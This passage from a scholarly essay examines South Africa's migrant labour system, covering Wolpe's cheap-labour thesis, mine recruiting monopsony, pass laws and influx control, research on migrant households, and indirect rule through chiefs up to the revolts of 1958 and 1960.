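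The crop figures are too poor to settle the matter. Moll calls his own maize series highly approximate, and it lacks official census figures for 1930–33 and 1940–45. Lipton (1976) doubted even the Tomlinson Commission's estimates from the early 1950s. The commission had noted that people began eating their maize before it was ripe, which made the harvest hard to measure, and she suspected it had not allowed for this. An agricultural economist she consulted said it would be difficult to get yields that low even by scattering the seed and leaving it. According to Moll, she put the true yield closer to 4.2 bags a hectare than to the commission's 2.4. If she was right, the reserves were still producing considerably more food in the 1950s than most of this debate has assumed.

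The most useful single figure may be one that Moll takes from the commission on mine wages. In 1941, migrants' earnings covered about two-thirds of what an average Transkei family consumed, on assumptions about farm output that Moll considers generous. Farming and all other sources covered at most the remaining third, which is close to the middle row of the illustration.

However, households differed too much for an average family to be very representative. Moll estimates that at least a third of Transkei households had no land by the 1940s, that around half had few or no animals, and that only about a tenth owned enough stock to be reasonably self-sufficient. Mines did not pay men more if their families had no land. A wage that was bearable for a family with ten cattle could be far too low for a family with none, so the subsidy was least available to the people who most needed it.

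### What the mines paid

If the support from home shrank and nothing else changed, migrants would have needed higher wages. But the economist Francis Wilson found in *Labour in the South African Gold Mines, 1911–1969* (1972) that African miners' cash earnings, adjusted for prices, were no higher in 1969 than in 1911.

This is compatible with Wolpe's claim that force replaced the subsidy after 1948. But long before apartheid the mines were also recruiting through a single organisation, which is enough to explain why wages stayed low. Up to half of their African workers came from outside South Africa between 1910 and 1940, so the mines did not depend on families in the Transkei to raise the next generation of miners. They could let wages fall below the cost of reproduction for a long time without running out of men.

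Families then had to go without. According to a summary of a 1966 survey that Wolpe quotes, almost half the children born in most reserves were dying before the age of five. He uses this figure to show that the reserves had stopped supporting their people. It also counts against the idea that wages must eventually rise to cover a family's needs, because many families evidently fell far short of those needs while the mines were still fully staffed.

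By the 1970s some economists were unsure whether labour was scarce at all. Knight (1977), in *Labour Supply in the South African Economy and its Implications for Agriculture*, asked whether South Africa was running out of unskilled workers or whether unemployed and underemployed people were building up in the reserves. If the latter was true, employers had little need for a subsidy from the reserves, because they could replace anyone who refused the wage.

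In Wilson's figures, white miners earned about twelve times as much as African miners in 1911 and about twenty times as much in 1969. Law and custom closed skilled jobs to Africans, and some of what the companies saved on African wages probably went to the white workers who held those jobs. Wolpe knew that white workers had a stake in cheap African labour, but his theory is mainly about profits, and low African wages alone cannot show how much the companies profited if white workers received part of the savings.

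### Whether this was why the government kept the reserves

Wolpe was inconsistent about whether the state kept the reserves to cheapen labour. He allowed that some effects of the 1913 Land Act were "possibly unintended", but he also wrote that it was no accident that the state had preserved chiefs, customary law and reserve land. The Chamber of Mines' statement shows that mine-owners valued the reserves in 1944, but not why Parliament had passed the Act thirty years earlier, when farmers seem to have pressed for it harder than the mines did.

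Low government spending on the reserves is another difficulty for the claim. If the reserves existed to grow part of the workers' food, one would expect ministers to have invested in them when harvests began to fail. Wolpe says that only outside investment could have kept production up, and that the state provided hardly any. He explains the rejection of the Tomlinson Commission's plan in the 1950s by arguing that it would have given the land to full-time farmers, and that the families who lost their plots would have moved to the towns with nothing to fall back on. But this doesn't explain the neglect of the 1920s, when, by his own account, the reserves still subsidised wages. Perhaps each mining company preferred to leave the expense to others, although companies that recruited together could presumably have shared this cost too.

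Moll gives more weight to political control. The reserves kept African families out of areas that the government considered white, made migrants easier to discipline and made it harder for trade unions to organise. This would explain why the government preserved people's rights to land and cattle into the 1960s, even where those rights were worth almost nothing. Moll thinks the rights still influenced how people saw themselves. A man who hoped to build up a herd and stop migrating might think of himself as a farmer having a bad few years, and had less in common with a townsman whose whole future depended on wages and rent. In Moll's view, the control weakened as incomes from the land fell, because people then looked to the towns and blamed the state.

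Migrants and their families had their own reasons for keeping the system going. Wolpe quotes the French anthropologist Claude Meillassoux, who pointed out that workers without old-age pensions, sick pay or unemployment benefit could not risk losing their place in a village. Many Africans would therefore have defended communal land and family obligations even if no official had cared about the wage bill.

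Robert Fine raised a more general objection in *The Antimonies of Neo-Marxism* (1990), a review of a later book by Wolpe. He observed that fascism, democracy and apartheid can all serve the interests of capital, so showing that apartheid was useful to employers does not explain why South Africa got apartheid rather than one of the others. To explain that, he argued, one has to look at the balance of strength between employers, workers and the groups in between.

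Fine also reversed Wolpe's account of the 1940s. If African workers had become so powerful, he asked, why did they not force the government into a compromise? He answered that the government of Jan Smuts, prime minister until 1948, had already defeated them, and that apartheid was a result of the defeat. The strike figures are consistent with both views, since strikes can increase before either a victory or a defeat for workers. However, Wolpe himself cites the biggest of these strikes, by African mineworkers in 1946, as an example of the state using force on behalf of employers, which fits Fine's account rather well.

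Deborah Posel objected on similar grounds to treating apartheid as a solution designed for capital. Her chapter in Beinart and Dubow's reader is about the conflicting interests inside the Afrikaner nationalist alliance before 1948. Some nationalist intellectuals wanted the white economy to stop using African labour, while farmers and businessmen wanted plenty of it under stricter control. A party that had not agreed on whether to use African workers can hardly have come to power with a plan for keeping their wages low. It might still have arrived at such a policy later by trial and error, but an explanation would then have to account for the mistakes made along the way.

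### Whether segregation was good for business

Wolpe was also writing against liberal economists who believed that racial laws held the economy back. One of them, D. Hobart Houghton, described migrant workers in 1960 as "men of two worlds", one modern and one traditional. According to White, Houghton saw this divide as a cause of South Africa's racial and economic troubles and proposed integration as the remedy. Liberals argued that migrants left before they had learned much, that the colour bar stopped firms from promoting capable people, and that badly paid workers could buy little.

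Wolpe replied that the two worlds were parts of one economy, and that the poverty of one helped to make the other profitable. He was right about the connection, but the costs that liberals described could also be real, because they fell on different firms from those that profited. A gold mine sold its product abroad and mostly needed large numbers of unskilled men, whereas a furniture factory needed local people who could afford furniture and workers who stayed long enough to become skilled. Merle Lipton developed this point in *Capitalism and Apartheid* (1985), arguing that white farmers and mine-owners had long benefited from laws that kept labour cheap and unskilled, that most manufacturers and shopkeepers had not, and that the balance shifted against apartheid as the economy changed.

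Wolpe's description of the 1948 election supports her more than his theory does. By his account, the large English-owned companies, including the mines, wanted to relax segregation slightly to deal with African militancy. Smuts's United Party campaigned on that policy and lost. White workers who feared competition, rising Afrikaner capitalists and perhaps small businessmen supported a harder line. So if apartheid rescued cheap labour, it did so against the wishes of some of the largest employers.

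Economists tried to sort out these gains and losses with formal models, as Richard Porter did in *A Model of the Southern African-Type Economy* (1978). Segregation combined several restrictions, and such models can change them one at a time. Limits on African land make unskilled labour cheaper because they leave workers with worse alternatives to wage work. Barring Africans from skilled jobs makes skilled labour more expensive, which benefits the whites who hold those jobs. An owner of capital could therefore sensibly want the land limits and oppose the job bar, a distinction that is lost when we ask whether owners of capital as a group wanted segregation.

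Wolpe eventually moved some way towards the liberal view. In the 1988 book that Fine reviewed, he wrote that the relation between capital and apartheid was "always simultaneously functional and contradictory", with the balance depending on the period. He argued that white domination had been essential when mining and farming led the economy, but became a growing obstacle when manufacturers wanted skilled, settled workers and a larger home market. Fine thought this argument was identical to the liberal one. He also complained that listing apartheid's harms to capital alongside its benefits still did not explain why the state had taken that form. The complaint is fair, but the revised theory can at least be tested, since it predicts which employers should have turned against apartheid and roughly when.

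### Rereadings since the 1970s

Anthropologists who lived in the villages raised a different problem. White revisits work, mostly from the late 1970s, by Colin Murray in Lesotho and Andrew Spiegel in Lesotho and the Transkei. Murray and Spiegel found that the households that farmed most successfully had often paid for their farming with wages, and were not the households least dependent on wages.

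A family's dependence on wages changed over a lifetime. A newly married couple lived almost entirely on what the man sent home. Over the years he used some of his wages to buy livestock and secured the use of fields, and for a while the family could rely more on farming. When he grew too old to migrate and his children left to set up their own homes, the farm declined and the old couple needed somebody else's wages. Sons often had little to spare. Murray thought bridewealth, the payment a husband makes to his wife's family, stayed so high in Lesotho because it gave older people a claim on their sons-in-law's earnings.

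White does not think these findings contradict Wolpe, who himself said that the subsidy was fading by the 1940s. That explanation seems too easy, because Moll's evidence shows migrants putting wages into cattle throughout the 1920s, when the subsidy was supposedly intact, and Sonjica had also bought his oxen and plough with wages. Wages and farming had long supported each other, and whether a family gave more to the mine than it got back probably depended on its stage of life as well as on the decade.

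White sees the subsidy continuing in a new form. Since 1994 the government has paid cash grants to poor households, mainly for children and the elderly, and he suggests that these help families to supply workers at low wages, much as reserve farming once did. The sociologists Edward Webster and Ben Scully have also revisited the cheap-labour thesis, asking how far rural households still support badly paid workers. The comparison between grants and reserve farming works best for households with a wage earner. Many have none, and a grant that keeps an unemployed family alive is not obviously a subsidy to any employer.

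White mainly criticises Wolpe for treating South Africa as too much of an exception. Employers everywhere rely on people, mostly women, who cook, clean and bring up children without pay, and this work lowers the wage a household needs. If so, unpaid family work cannot by itself explain why African wages in South Africa were so low. South Africa was unusual in that the law made the worker's family do this work in another territory, and he risked arrest if he tried to bring them to live with him.

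## Migrant labour: passes, recruiting monopolies and divided families

Under the migrant labour system of southern Africa, employers hired men on temporary contracts, and the law kept their families and permanent homes in another territory. The system ruled out choices open to an ordinary seasonal worker, who can stay, change employers or send for his wife. Many miners wanted to go home and would have done so without any law, but a man who wanted to stay usually could not.

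In *The Functions and Reproduction of Migrant Labor* (1976), the sociologist Michael Burawoy compared South African miners with Mexican farm workers in California. He divided the reproduction of labour into maintenance (feeding and housing the worker from day to day) and renewal (raising the people who will replace him). Most workers do both in one place. A migrant lives near his job while his children grow up somewhere poorer, where a family can live on less. Burawoy argued that employers could therefore pay migrants less than local workers.

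Unlike Wolpe's subsidy argument, this one holds even if the family grows little food. Employers gain as long as the family's living costs are low and nobody at the place of work has to provide its house, school or clinic. The argument can therefore explain why migrant labour stayed cheap after farming in the reserves had declined.

Families normally try to live together, so a system of migrant labour needs some way to keep them apart. For Mexican workers in California, it was the national border and the threat of deportation. South Africa could use its borders in the same way against men from Mozambique, but for men from the Transkei it had to create a border inside the country. In both California and South Africa, migrants had no vote where they worked, so they could not change the rules. Burawoy also noted that Californian farms hired Mexicans alongside local workers, whereas the gold mines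 relied on migrants for nearly all their unskilled labour.

### A Malawian miner's contract

Dinkelman and Mariotti (2015), in *The Long Run Effects of Labor Migration on Human Capital Formation*, describe how a man in Malawi got a job on the gold mines in the 1950s and 1960s. His chief, and then the tax office, had to confirm that he owed no tax. He then travelled to a recruiting station, where staff gave him a medical examination, mainly to check that he weighed enough. He took the station's approval to the district officer to get his travel documents, then returned to the station to wait for transport.

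At the mine, a migrant worker sorted coloured shapes in a test that determined whether he would work with machinery. Further tests of his eyesight, weight, height and stamina determined whether he would do very heavy, heavy or light work. His pass tied him to his employer, and leaving before the contract ended was a crime.

The migrant worker lived in a compound, a guarded hostel where the company housed African men in shared rooms, often grouped by ethnic origin. Compounds were cheap and made it easier for managers to watch workers and isolate strikers. The law was only partly responsible for keeping families out. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated abuses under apartheid, reported that the Anglo American Corporation had permission to house 3 per cent of its African workers with their families. The company admitted that it had not housed even that many.

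Managers still classified African workers by ethnic group late in the apartheid period. When a fire at the Kinross mine killed 177 workers in 1986, the company named the white men who had died. According to a trade-union submission to the TRC, it announced the black dead only as totals, such as "Sotho 45" and "Malawi 15".

A miner from Malawi usually worked for two years. Under an agreement that Malawi signed in 1967, the recruiting organisation held back two-thirds of his wages until he returned. In 1969 this deferred pay came to about 276 kwacha for a two-year contract, or 138 a year. The deferred pay alone was nearly 50% more than the 94 kwacha or so that a worker on a Malawian estate earned in 1968. The miner could not choose how much to defer or when to go home, and he had to spend some time at home before he could sign another contract.

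The mines also withheld the interest on deferred pay from the men who had earned it. *‘Not Wholly Justified’* (Glover and Money, 2021) traces this interest through letters and minutes in the recruiters' archives. Interest on foreign miners' wages went to their governments, which treated it as a kind of tax. For South Africans, who could choose whether to defer their pay, the interest went into a welfare fund that the mining industry controlled and whose board never had an African member.

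In the Transkei, the fund spent generously on government-appointed chiefs and on schools for disabled children, but repeatedly refused to pay for schools for able-bodied children. Glover and Money conclude that the industry was buying the support of local elites while protecting its supply of unskilled men. The fund's choice to pay only for the schooling of children who were unlikely to become miners supports this conclusion, since a wish to save money would not explain it.

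### How the mines stopped competing for workers

From 1902 the Bank of England fixed the price of the Witwatersrand's gold, so mine-owners could not charge more when their costs rose. They had little control over the price of machinery or power, so African wages were the easiest cost to hold down. But a mine that needed men could attract them from its neighbours by paying more. Soon after it was formed in the late nineteenth century, the Chamber of Mines agreed on a ceiling for African wages (Maqutu 2022). A later rule limited the average wage at each mine, so a mine could pay some men more only by paying others less.

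An agreement on wages was hard to keep while private recruiters competed for men. Recruiters and traders advanced cash or cattle, which families could use before the miner had earned anything. In Pondoland, the total value of the larger advances rose from £142 in mid-1904 to £17,264 a year later. Mine-owners disliked the expense and thought private recruiters encouraged men to desert one mine for another.

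After three failed attempts at a joint system for buying labour, the Chamber set up the Native Recruiting Corporation in 1912. It recruited in South Africa and the High Commission Territories, while the older Witwatersrand Native Labour Association (Wenela) recruited further north. The law already limited advances to £2, and between 1912 and 1918 officials cut the number of recruiting licences in the Transkei by three-quarters. The Corporation then lent traders the money for the small advances that remained legal. According to Glover and Money, deferred pay helped win over the traders, because miners brought their wages home and spent them in local shops. By 1920 the Chamber controlled recruitment across the region.

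Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. Suppose the mines together employ 1,000 men at £30 a year and need 100 more, who will come only for £33. If everyone gets the same rate, the wage bill rises from £30,000 to £36,300, so the extra men cost £63 each. A small mine competing with others would ignore most of that cost, because it would not be paying its rivals' workers. It would offer £33, and its rivals would have to match it. Mines that hire jointly bear the whole cost, so they look for men elsewhere. If they can bring 100 men from a distant territory for £30 in wages and £3 in transport, those men cost only £33 each.

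The mines recruited so far away so that, if men in Pondoland held out for better pay, the Chamber could look for replacements in Mozambique, Basutoland or Nyasaland. The Portuguese authorities in Mozambique had reason to keep sending men, because they received part of the miners' deferred pay in gold. South Africa banned recruiting in tropical areas in 1913, after many recruits from there had died of pneumonia, but the Chamber got the ban lifted in the 1930s. By 1937 Wenela had stations throughout Nyasaland.

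Wilson attributed the long stagnation in African miners' pay to collusion between the mining groups, and the TRC agreed that their joint buying of labour kept wages lower than they would otherwise have been until at least the mid-1970s. No one can know what the mines would have paid if they had competed for workers. The fixed gold price would still have limited wages, but it cannot explain why the Chamber needed rules to stop its members from offering more.

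### When Malawi withdrew its workers

Malawi (Nyasaland until independence in 1964) showed how much a government could achieve by refusing to supply workers. The 1967 agreement removed the limits on recruiting, and the number of Malawians on the mines tripled to about 120,000. In April 1974 a plane taking miners home crashed and killed 74 of them. President Hastings Banda stopped all recruiting and called home those already on the mines, and by 1975 almost none were left. Mozambique's independence that year made another large source of labour uncertain.

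The Chamber of Mines turned to the homelands for workers. Figures collected by Glover and Money show that the number of miners from the Transkei rose from 51,402 in 1973 to 167,271 in 1977. The share of South Africans, including people from the homelands, among migrants on the gold mines rose from 23 to 62 per cent.

African wages rose sharply in the same years, probably in part because the mines needed to attract these men. The price of gold had also risen after governments stopped fixing it, so the two causes are hard to separate. Malawians at home did not benefit from the higher wages. Banda had cut off the mines' largest foreign workforce at once. When he allowed recruiting again in 1977, the mines had found other workers and no longer trusted Malawi as a supplier, and recruitment never returned to its old level.

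### Passes and the right to live in town

Pass laws were much older than the mines. According to themaximin, a proclamation of 1797 used passes to control Africans' entry into the Cape. Mine-owners later used them to catch deserters, and city governments used them to limit the number of Africans in town. From 1952 the government combined the various papers into one "reference book", which African men had to carry at all times. It extended the requirement to women over the following decade.

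Section 10 of the main law on urban areas, as Parliament rewrote it in 1952, banned Africans from staying in a town for more than 72 hours unless they met one of these conditions:

- They had lived there continuously since birth.
- They had worked there for one employer for ten years, or lived there lawfully for fifteen.
- They were the wife, unmarried daughter or young son of someone who qualified in either of those ways, and normally lived with him.
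- They had a permit from a labour bureau.

People called the first three "Section 10 rights". They applied only to a particular town, so someone born in Johannesburg had no right to live in Durban. They also split the African workforce. A man with these rights could look for a better job without leaving town, while a migrant had only a permit and had to leave if he lost his job. A government circular of 1967, quoted in Dinkelman's *Long Run Health Repercussions of Drought Shocks* (2015), described Africans as "only temporarily resident" in the white areas, for as long as they offered their labour there.

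The ten-year rule should have let some migrants settle. In 1968 new government regulations limited their contracts to one year and required them to go home before each renewal. Officials then claimed that because of these breaks, no migrant had worked continuously. Mehlolo Rikhoto, who had worked for the same engineering firm for more than ten years, challenged this in court and won on appeal in 1983. Until then, a man could spend his whole working life in a city without gaining the right to bring his family there.

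The labour bureaux extended influx control into the homelands. A man looking for work had to register with the bureau in his own district, and employers sent their requests for workers to particular bureaux. He therefore couldn't legally go to Johannesburg and ask for work at factory gates. The 1968 regulations added tribal labour bureaux, run by chiefs and their staff. A chief could hold up the registration of someone who owed local taxes or had quarrelled with him, so even men who despised him needed his goodwill. But he could only choose among the men who wanted work. Employers decided how many to hire and what to pay, and the South African government decided where the workers could live.

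The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws between 1916 and 1984. People still came to the cities illegally because they could live much better there. Dinkelman cites an estimate that a man who worked illegally in a city for nine months of the year and spent the other three in jail would have a standard of living 700 per cent higher than a worker who stayed in the Ciskei. Influx control could not remove that gap, but it made illegal workers easier to underpay, since anyone who complained risked arrest.

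### Contract labour in Namibia

In South West Africa, now Namibia, white farms, mines and fisheries relied on contract workers, most of them from Ovamboland in the far north. A single recruiting organisation graded men by physical fitness and assigned them to employers, so recruits could not choose their jobs or employers. In December 1971 workers in Walvis Bay and Windhoek went on strike against the contract system, and by January well over 10,000 had joined them. The authorities sent many strikers from the compounds back to Ovamboland, which left employers without workers.

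The government abolished the recruiting organisation in January 1972. Labour offices under the homeland authorities took over recruitment, and new contracts named the employer and the type of work. The strikers had won some choice of employer, but workers still had to carry passes and leave their families behind in Ovamboland, where the law still required them to keep their homes.

### Families in Lesotho

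According to Whisson's *Review of Murray's Families Divided*, Colin Murray wanted to know why the migrant labour system did not end when Basutoland became independent as Lesotho in 1966. For *Families Divided* (1981), Murray did fieldwork in five villages between 1972 and 1974 and returned briefly in 1978. He collected people's work histories and followed families through marriages, births, absences and deaths.

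He found that wages paid for much of the farming and that differences in wealth depended largely on how many people each wage earner supported. A household with two miners and three children could do well, while a widow without a son at work might have fields she couldn't afford to plough. Long absences broke up some marriages, but men without pensions still had reason to keep their ties to the village.

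Murray argues that the loss of land and grain markets had made Basutoland a labour reserve long before it became independent as Lesotho in 1966. Independence alone could not reverse this. South Africa had also tightened its border in 1963, which made it harder for people from Lesotho to settle there and left them more dependent on temporary contracts. Murray's evidence from five villages cannot show how common each kind of household was, but the family histories reveal changes that a single-year survey would miss.

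### Schooling in Malawi's recruiting districts

Mine wages could also improve a family's prospects. Dinkelman and Mariotti measured one such effect by comparing the education of adults from Malawian districts that had contained a Wenela station since the 1930s with that of adults from districts that had not. The stations made mine jobs easier to get, so their districts received much more money when recruiting expanded in 1967, and again when the miners came home with their deferred pay after 1974.

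The study compared people young enough for primary school during these years with people already too old for it, using census data from 1977 and 1998. It then tested whether the gap between the two groups was larger in districts with stations. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for the better school attendance those districts already had.

The younger group in the recruiting districts gained an extra 0.12 to 0.18 years of schooling, an increase of 4.8 to 6.9 per cent on the adult average of about two and a half years. Between one and two more adults in every hundred had attended any primary school. The effect was larger after the miners had returned with their savings, which suggests that money mattered. School fees for three children cost about 12 per cent of a farm worker's annual wage. Girls gained as much as boys, so families were probably not just preparing their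 sons for better mining jobs.

The estimate is a net effect, so it includes any harm to schooling from fathers' absence. It could be too high if education in the recruiting districts would have improved faster anyway, although the study adjusts for several earlier differences between districts. It also leaves out harms unrelated to schooling. According to the TRC, about 69,000 miners died in accidents in South Africa between 1900 and 1993. In 1993, 1,100 per 100,000 gold miners developed active tuberculosis. Men who became too ill to work usually went home, where their families had to nurse them.

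### Drought in the homelands

Dinkelman studied people who had been small children in the homelands during a drought. Families there had little good land or medical care, and the pass laws made it hard for them to move somewhere better. She matched a 10 per cent sample of the 1996 census, covering Africans born between 1948 and 1986, with local rainfall records. She then compared people born in the same district in different years, who had lived through different amounts of drought before the age of five.

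Average exposure to drought raised the share of people with a serious disability by 0.18 percentage points, or 3.5 per cent. For men the increase was 0.26 points, or 5.2 per cent. The comparison is convincing because it draws on many droughts over almost forty years. But everyone in the sample came from a homeland, so the result alone cannot show whether restrictions on movement worsened the effect.

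To test this, Dinkelman compared the TBVC states with the other six homelands, assuming that the TBVC states were harder to leave. Drought raised male disability by 0.32 percentage points in the TBVC states and by 0.17 in the other homelands. This difference disappeared among boys born between 1987 and 1993, after the repeal of the pass laws. She suggests that families in the TBVC states could by then get more help from relatives working outside.

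That explanation is plausible but much less well supported than the finding about drought. Dinkelman dates the reintegration of the homelands to 1986, but the TBVC states remained formally separate until 1994, so it is unclear whether their residents gained the most freedom when the pass laws ended. The measured difference in movement was also small. By 1986, 9 per cent of people in the TBVC states had permanently left their district, compared with 11 per cent in the other homelands. Dinkelman acknowledges that access to credit or savings may also have differed.

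There is better evidence that wages from outside helped families cope. In 1970 the recorded money that migrants sent to the homelands equalled the entire health budget for those areas. Dinkelman also cites Mariotti's finding that boys in some homelands grew taller after incomes rose suddenly in the mid-1970s, when the mines were hiring there in large numbers. When the maize failed, a family that had got a son a contract on the mines could buy food instead of having to manage with what was left in the field.

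## Rule through chiefs

Chiefs gave out land, judged disputes between neighbours and could hold up a man's registration for work, but they kept their jobs only as long as the government wanted them to. This was indirect rule, in which a ruling power governs a subject population through chiefs it recognises, pays and can dismiss. It was cheap because a few white officials could control a large district. It also meant that people often blamed chiefs for orders they had not chosen.

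### Mamdani's "decentralised despotism"

In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), the Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani argued that colonial states in Africa divided the people they ruled into two groups. Citizens, most of them white, lived under civil law and had rights they could enforce against the government. Subjects, the rural African majority, lived under "customary" law, and state-appointed authorities decided what the custom was.

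Mamdani called the result "decentralised despotism". A chief made local rules, enforced them and tried the people who broke them, and Mamdani compared these combined powers to a clenched fist. People who thought a chief had treated them unfairly could complain to him or to the white official above him, who usually needed the chief's help, but they could not vote the chief out. Custom also made government policy harder to oppose. If a chief ordered a pasture to be fenced, for example, a man who refused could seem to be defying tradition.

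Mamdani thought apartheid was the typical form of the colonial state in Africa, though scholars had usually treated it as an exception. South African ministers borrowed heavily from the law of British Natal, which supports his view, and Evans also sees the homelands as a continuation of British practice. The timing fits less well, because by the 1950s other colonial governments were looking for moderate nationalists who could help them withdraw, while South Africa was giving chiefs more work.

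### What the 1927 Act took away

Before colonial rule, chiefs generally governed with councillors, many of them relatives, and in many places they called assemblies of men to discuss important decisions. Women and younger men had little say. The risk of losing followers probably restrained chiefs more than councillors and assemblies did. A chief needed people to fight for him and pay him tribute, and while land was plentiful, unhappy followers could leave and join a rival. Leaving became much harder once the reserves had fixed boundaries and no empty land.

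Colonial governments had treated chiefs differently in each part of the country. Natal had made its lieutenant-governor "Supreme Chief" of Africans in 1850, while the Cape relied more on magistrates and headmen. According to South African History Online, the government did not recognise chiefs in the Orange Free State in the Union's early years. The Native Administration Act of 1927 was meant to replace these different arrangements with a single system close to Natal's.

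The Act made the Governor-General, who acted on the cabinet's advice, Supreme Chief in every province except the Cape. He could appoint anyone as a chief, define chiefs' duties and depose them. Under Natal's code of 1932, the Supreme Chief could also split or merge tribes, demand labour for public works and fine a whole community for hiding evidence of a crime. The code also barred the courts from reviewing his actions.

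The bill had not originally given him the title. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1927), a member who had been a native commissioner in the Transvaal called this its "one outstanding defect". He remembered two court challenges to the Supreme Chief's power there and blamed them on a law that had never defined that power. Politicians also worried about the Industrial and Commercial Workers' Union, which was recruiting Africans in the reserves as well as in towns. Evans explains that they hoped tribal authority would keep rural people out of radical politics.

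Evans finds that the Act made chiefs less accountable to commoners by weakening local councils and assemblies. Even without a ban on assemblies, a chief who owed his post to the Governor-General had less reason to listen to his councillors and followers, because he could keep it after they had turned against him.

His formal powers were small, though. In LawLibrary's text of the Act as of 1944, a chief could try only the offences that the Governor-General specified, and could fine no more than £5 or two cattle. The loser could appeal to the native commissioner, a white official, but in a civil case worth less than £5 he could do so only if the commissioner thought it raised an important point of law. The Governor-General could take away a chief's court at any time. A later version, in South African History Online's *Black Administration Act 38 of 1927* (1927), barred chiefs from imprisoning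 anyone and from trying offences against people who were not black.

Mamdani's image of a clenched fist therefore describes well how the chief's powers were combined, but it makes him sound more powerful than he was. The chief could fine a man two cattle in court, and could probably harm him more by refusing him a field.

### The "toy telephone"

The Natives Representative Council, the advisory body of 1936, dealt with the whole country and had no land or jobs to give out. According to The Spectator's *The South African Natives* (1949), its members were twelve elected Africans, four nominated Africans and six officials.

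African organisations had opposed the laws that set up the council, but one of their largest gatherings voted against a boycott and decided to give the council a trial. Z. K. Matthews (1946), a professor who sat on the council, described the trial in a pamphlet. Smuts had hoped that the council might grow into a "Native Parliament", but he attended only its first meeting, in 1937. Other ministers and most members of Parliament stayed away. The Minister of Native Affairs sometimes opened a session, and a senior official warned the councillors not to reply to the Minister's speech except to thank him.

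The law required the government to consult the council on bills that affected Africans, but in practice ministers decided which bills those were. In 1945 the minister did not refer a major law on Africans in towns to the council, arguing that it only consolidated existing rules. That same year, a bill allowing the provinces to charge Africans a hospital tax had already reached Parliament when someone noticed that it affected Africans. Officials called the council to Pretoria on a Friday to give its views, which an envoy was to deliver in Cape Town the following Monday.

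The council also asked for laws to recognise African trade unions, abolish the pass laws and tax Africans according to their income. It sent detailed reports on these and other subjects, but by Matthews's account the government acted on very few of them.

In August 1946 the council met in Pretoria while African mineworkers were on strike a few miles away. Matthews put the number involved at 50,000, and some had been killed. No minister came to tell the council what was happening. On 14 August the councillors, who said they had been "asked to operate a toy telephone", adjourned indefinitely. South African History Online's *Zig Zags of opportunism* criticises them from the left for asking an African conference, six weeks later, for a mandate to go back.

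According to the encyclopaedia article *Natives Representative Council*, the councillors believed that Parliament could not pass laws on African affairs without a council to consult. But ministers had already got round the duty to consult while the council was sitting. In May 1947 Smuts offered self-government under a reformed council. The members rejected the offer because he would not repeal the discriminatory laws. When they met again in January 1949, officials of the new National Party government told them this would be their last meeting. Parliament formally abolished the council in 1951, in the same Act that created tribal authorities.

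Govan Mbeki, an African nationalist who had served on the Transkei's council, thought that the government created tribal authorities in direct response to this revolt. A 1959 speech by Verwoerd, which Evans quotes, supports this view. Verwoerd complained that the council had created "the wrong impressions in the minds of the Bantu masses". Members from all over the country had used it to discuss laws that applied to all Africans, and a tribal authority would give them no such opportunity.

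### The Bantu Authorities Act and the Transkei council

The 1951 Act made chiefs and headmen responsible for allocating land, for welfare and pensions, and for local development, according to South African History Online's *Bantu Authorities Act of 1951* (2012). Chiefs had worked for the government before, but they now headed a layer of its bureaucracy and drew a salary for it. The government was supposed to set up the bodies they headed "with due regard to native law and custom", a phrase that South Africa's Constitutional Court later quoted, but the government itself decided what that meant.

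At first, Kaiser Matanzima was one of the few chiefs in the Transkei who liked the Act. The territory already had a council, the United Transkeian Territories General Council, or Bunga. The white chief magistrate presided over it, and the other members were magistrates and African councillors from each district, some of whom the government nominated. A local rate on huts and land paid for its work.

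Verwoerd and his chief official, W. W. M. Eiselen, tried to win over the chiefs in the Bunga with promises of more money and autonomy. In 1955 the Bunga accepted the new policy "in its entirety", and Parliament hurriedly passed a law replacing it with tribal authorities.

Officials approached the Bunga partly because it had avoided criticising the government. I would guess that the two councils also differed in what their members could gain. The Bunga already ran local services, so a promise of more money and fewer white supervisors appealed to its chiefs. The members of the national council wanted the pass laws repealed, which no minister was willing to offer. The Bunga's vote was a poor guide to opinion in the Transkei, as the Pondoland revolt showed five years later.

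### Betterment

From the late 1930s the government tried to stop soil erosion in the reserves through schemes it called betterment and, later, rehabilitation. Officials divided the land into areas for houses, crops and grazing. They moved scattered households into villages, fenced the pastures, limited livestock numbers and culled the excess animals.

Moll's figures show that cattle in the Transkei were losing weight and dying in greater numbers. I. B. Tabata, of the All African Convention, argued that the cause was a shortage of land, and that officials were blaming people for owning too many animals. The government's actions strengthened his case. It had stopped buying land for the reserves during the war, and according to Matthews it used some of the farms it had already bought to graze white people's cattle for a fee.

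For many migrants cattle were savings and a pension, so a cull destroyed part of what they had earned in the mines. A family that lost one or two of its few oxen might no longer have a team to plough with. People who had to move lost houses they had built, and sometimes had to walk further to their fields. Some suspected that the scheme was meant to leave fewer people living off the land and more working for wages. The Bunga and its Ciskei counterpart had both approved the scheme, but Matthews found little enthusiasm for it among ordinary people.

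Evans cites research showing that tenants, and women who depended on male relatives for a home, were more willing than others to take a site in the new settlements, which offered them some independence.

During the 1950s the new authorities had to enforce these measures. Before then, a chief could tell his followers that white officials were responsible for the culling and that he had argued against it. Now he had to carry it out himself. He lost support if he did so and could lose his post if he refused. Although he had not decided how many cattle a family could keep or how much land the reserve had, he was the person his followers could reach.

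### The revolts of 1958 and 1960

In Sekhukhuneland, a Pedi area of the northern Transvaal, opposition to betterment and to tribal authorities became a single struggle. Migrants working in the cities helped organise it and had links with the African National Congress (ANC) and the Communist Party. The government removed the paramount chief, Morwamotse Sekhukhune, and banished him to the Transkei. In May 1958 police fired on a crowd at his capital. People then attacked chiefs and others they accused of helping the government, and killed several. The police arrested hundreds.

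The rebels wanted to keep a paramount chief who answered to them, not to abolish chiefs. They attacked people who had accepted the government's terms.

In eastern Pondoland the paramount chief, Botha Sigcau, sided with the government. His opponents met on hilltops, so people called their movement "the mountain". They burned the homes of chiefs and headmen who supported tribal authorities, and refused to pay taxes. On 6 June 1960 police attacked a meeting at Ngquza Hill and killed eleven people. Women were among the movement's most outspoken supporters, though it kept them out of its leadership. Betterment threatened their fields, and the government was forcing them to carry passes.

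At the end of November the government imposed emergency regulations on the Transkei. They allowed detention without trial, restricted meetings and made it an offence to treat a chief with disrespect. The police and army detained thousands of people. The regulations were still in force when the Transkei became self-governing in 1963.

The two revolts support Mamdani's view that chiefs answered to the officials above them. When their people rejected them, the chiefs who had accepted the new system survived because the police and army protected them. The revolts also show that protecting chiefs by force was an expensive way to govern. A chief was useful to officials mainly because people would obey him without soldiers present.

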